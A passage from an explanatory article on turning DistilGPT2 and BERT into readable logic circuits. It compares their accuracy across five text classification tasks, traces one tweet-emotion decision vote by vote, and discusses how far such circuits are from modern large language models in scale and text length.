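The researchers decide which distinctions to keep by starting with the last block and working backwards. If the later blocks treat two states alike, the circuit merges them. They also use only training examples that the network classifies correctly, so that the circuit doesn't use its few states to reproduce the network's mistakes. In one run, this raised accuracy on the tweets from 66.4% to 68.3%.

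Steps 2 and 3 still add and compare scores. In a stricter version, learned rules select the tokens, so everything before the final vote is a rule. The table compares both versions with the original network and with a bag of words, a classifier that adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order.

| Task | DistilGPT2 | Circuit with attention scores | Circuit with attention rules | Bag of words |
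|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion of a tweet (TweetEval) | 74.7% | 67.7% | 56.4% | 64.0% |
| Positive or negative film review (SST-2) | 88.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 76.3% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 80.1% | 70.7% | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 76.5% | 67.1% | 65.6% | 68.1% |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 74.2% | 67.0% | 68.7% | 62.9% |

The circuit with attention scores lost between 7 and 11 points and was usually only slightly better than the bag of words. On the last two tasks, MRPC and CoLA, neither circuit did better than a program that always gives the most common answer, which is correct for about 68% of the MRPC test pairs and 69% of the CoLA test sentences.

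With its attention written as rules, the circuit lost another 11 points on the tweets and did worse than the bag of words on four of the five tasks, possibly because a rule applies to each pair of tokens separately. With scores, the circuit can select the most relevant token in the tweet, even if none is a strong match.

BERT gave similar results. Its first six blocks reached 80.0% on the tweets, while the circuits made from them scored 71.1% with attention scores and 61.8% with attention rules. BiBERT, a version of BERT that has one-bit weights but still uses some ordinary arithmetic, averaged 72.4% across the five tasks, while the better circuit averaged 70.9%.

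### Where the accuracy goes

The conversion works backwards, so the researchers could stop after any block and leave the earlier ones unchanged. The table shows DistilGPT2's percentage accuracy on the tweets.

| Blocks converted, from the last | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With attention scores | 74.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 67.7 |
| With attention rules | 74.7 | 75.3 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 65.7 | 61.0 | 56.4 |

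Converting the last two blocks with attention scores caused almost no loss, and nearly all of the loss came from the four blocks closer to the input text. By the last blocks, the network has already extracted most of the information it needs to name the emotion, so a few rules can complete the classification. Spanioli and David's circuits benefit in the same way, since Gemma processes the text before a few gates compute the decision.

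The complete circuit retains some of how the network works. On 2,000 tweets from other tasks, it gave the same answer as DistilGPT2 62.3% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the bag of words. If the circuit had only learned which words go with which emotion, it should have done no better than the bag of words.

### Reading the converted circuit

The researchers trace one decision, about the tweet "So exhausted I could cry" followed by a crying emoji. The circuit correctly answers "sadness", 495 votes ahead of "joy". Of the 61 facts that were true of this tweet, three counted most:

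| Fact about the selected tokens | Words that share the code or state | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has the word code of "exhausted" | feel, feeling, alone | +75 | −19 |
| One has the word code of "cry" | bad, lack | +37 | −50 |
| One is in a certain state, as "exhausted" is | heart, miss, lost | +79 | −3 |

Together, these facts account for 263 votes of the 495-vote lead, or just over half. The rest comes from the other 58 facts and the fixed number of votes that each emotion starts with. The explanation is exact because these are the numbers the circuit adds up, but it is still a tally like those of other logic gate networks.

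The groups of words also show how coarse the codes are. "Exhausted" has the same code as "feel", so in the first fact the circuit can't distinguish a tired person from someone who feels wonderful. A reader has to guess what "heart", "miss" and "lost" have in common, and the guess may not fit the state's other words.

The whole circuit is much harder to read than one decision. Up to 2,262 facts can carry votes. The rules that move tokens between states contain only 1,436 conditions, few enough for a patient person to read, but the attention tables add about 227,000 more when written as logic. The table that assigns states and codes to tokens takes up 99% of the circuit's storage. Statistical clustering of DistilGPT2's internal numbers produced that table, so it contains no rules that explain why two words belong together.

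### The distance from current language models

These systems differ greatly in how they divide the work between logic and other components.

| System | What handles the words | Logical part |
|---|---|---|
| LNN for linking names | Spelling formulas, word vectors, BERT and sometimes BLINK | Up to 72 adjustable numbers |
| Monitoring circuits | Gemma-2-9B, with 9 billion parameters, and sparse autoencoders | 3.5 gates on average |
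| Transformer with logic neurons | Embedding, attention and other layers with 2.9 million parameters | 128 logic neurons |
| Recurrent gate network | A learned table of 16.4 million bits | 1.53 million gates |
| Circuit made from DistilGPT2 | A table of 47.5 million bits | About 228,000 conditions |

Only the monitoring circuits work with a model of more than a few hundred million parameters, and they leave that model unchanged. The largest fully converted network in the table is DistilGPT2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 12,000 times as many as DistilGPT2.

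There is some evidence that larger gate networks would translate better. In tests with 10,000 to 50 million gates or weights, the recurrent gate network's accuracy on the training data rose with size about as steeply as the GRU's. But the comparison counts each gate once, although training adjusts 16 numbers per gate, and accuracy on training data is weak evidence of accuracy on new sentences.

Text length is another obstacle. The gate network translated sentences of up to 16 tokens, and the circuit made from DistilGPT2 accepts up to 64. That circuit's word table has a separate entry for every token at every position, so it grows in proportion to the text's length. For a 100,000-token document, the same format would need about 9 gigabytes, more than 50 times the size of DistilGPT2's own weights at 16 bits each.

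The converted circuits also do only one narrow task each. A circuit that sorts tweets by emotion can't answer a question or finish a sentence, although DistilGPT2 was originally a model for generating text. The circuit chooses among only four emotions, whereas generating text requires choosing among the 50,000 tokens in DistilGPT2's vocabulary. The researchers leave converting text-generating models for future work.
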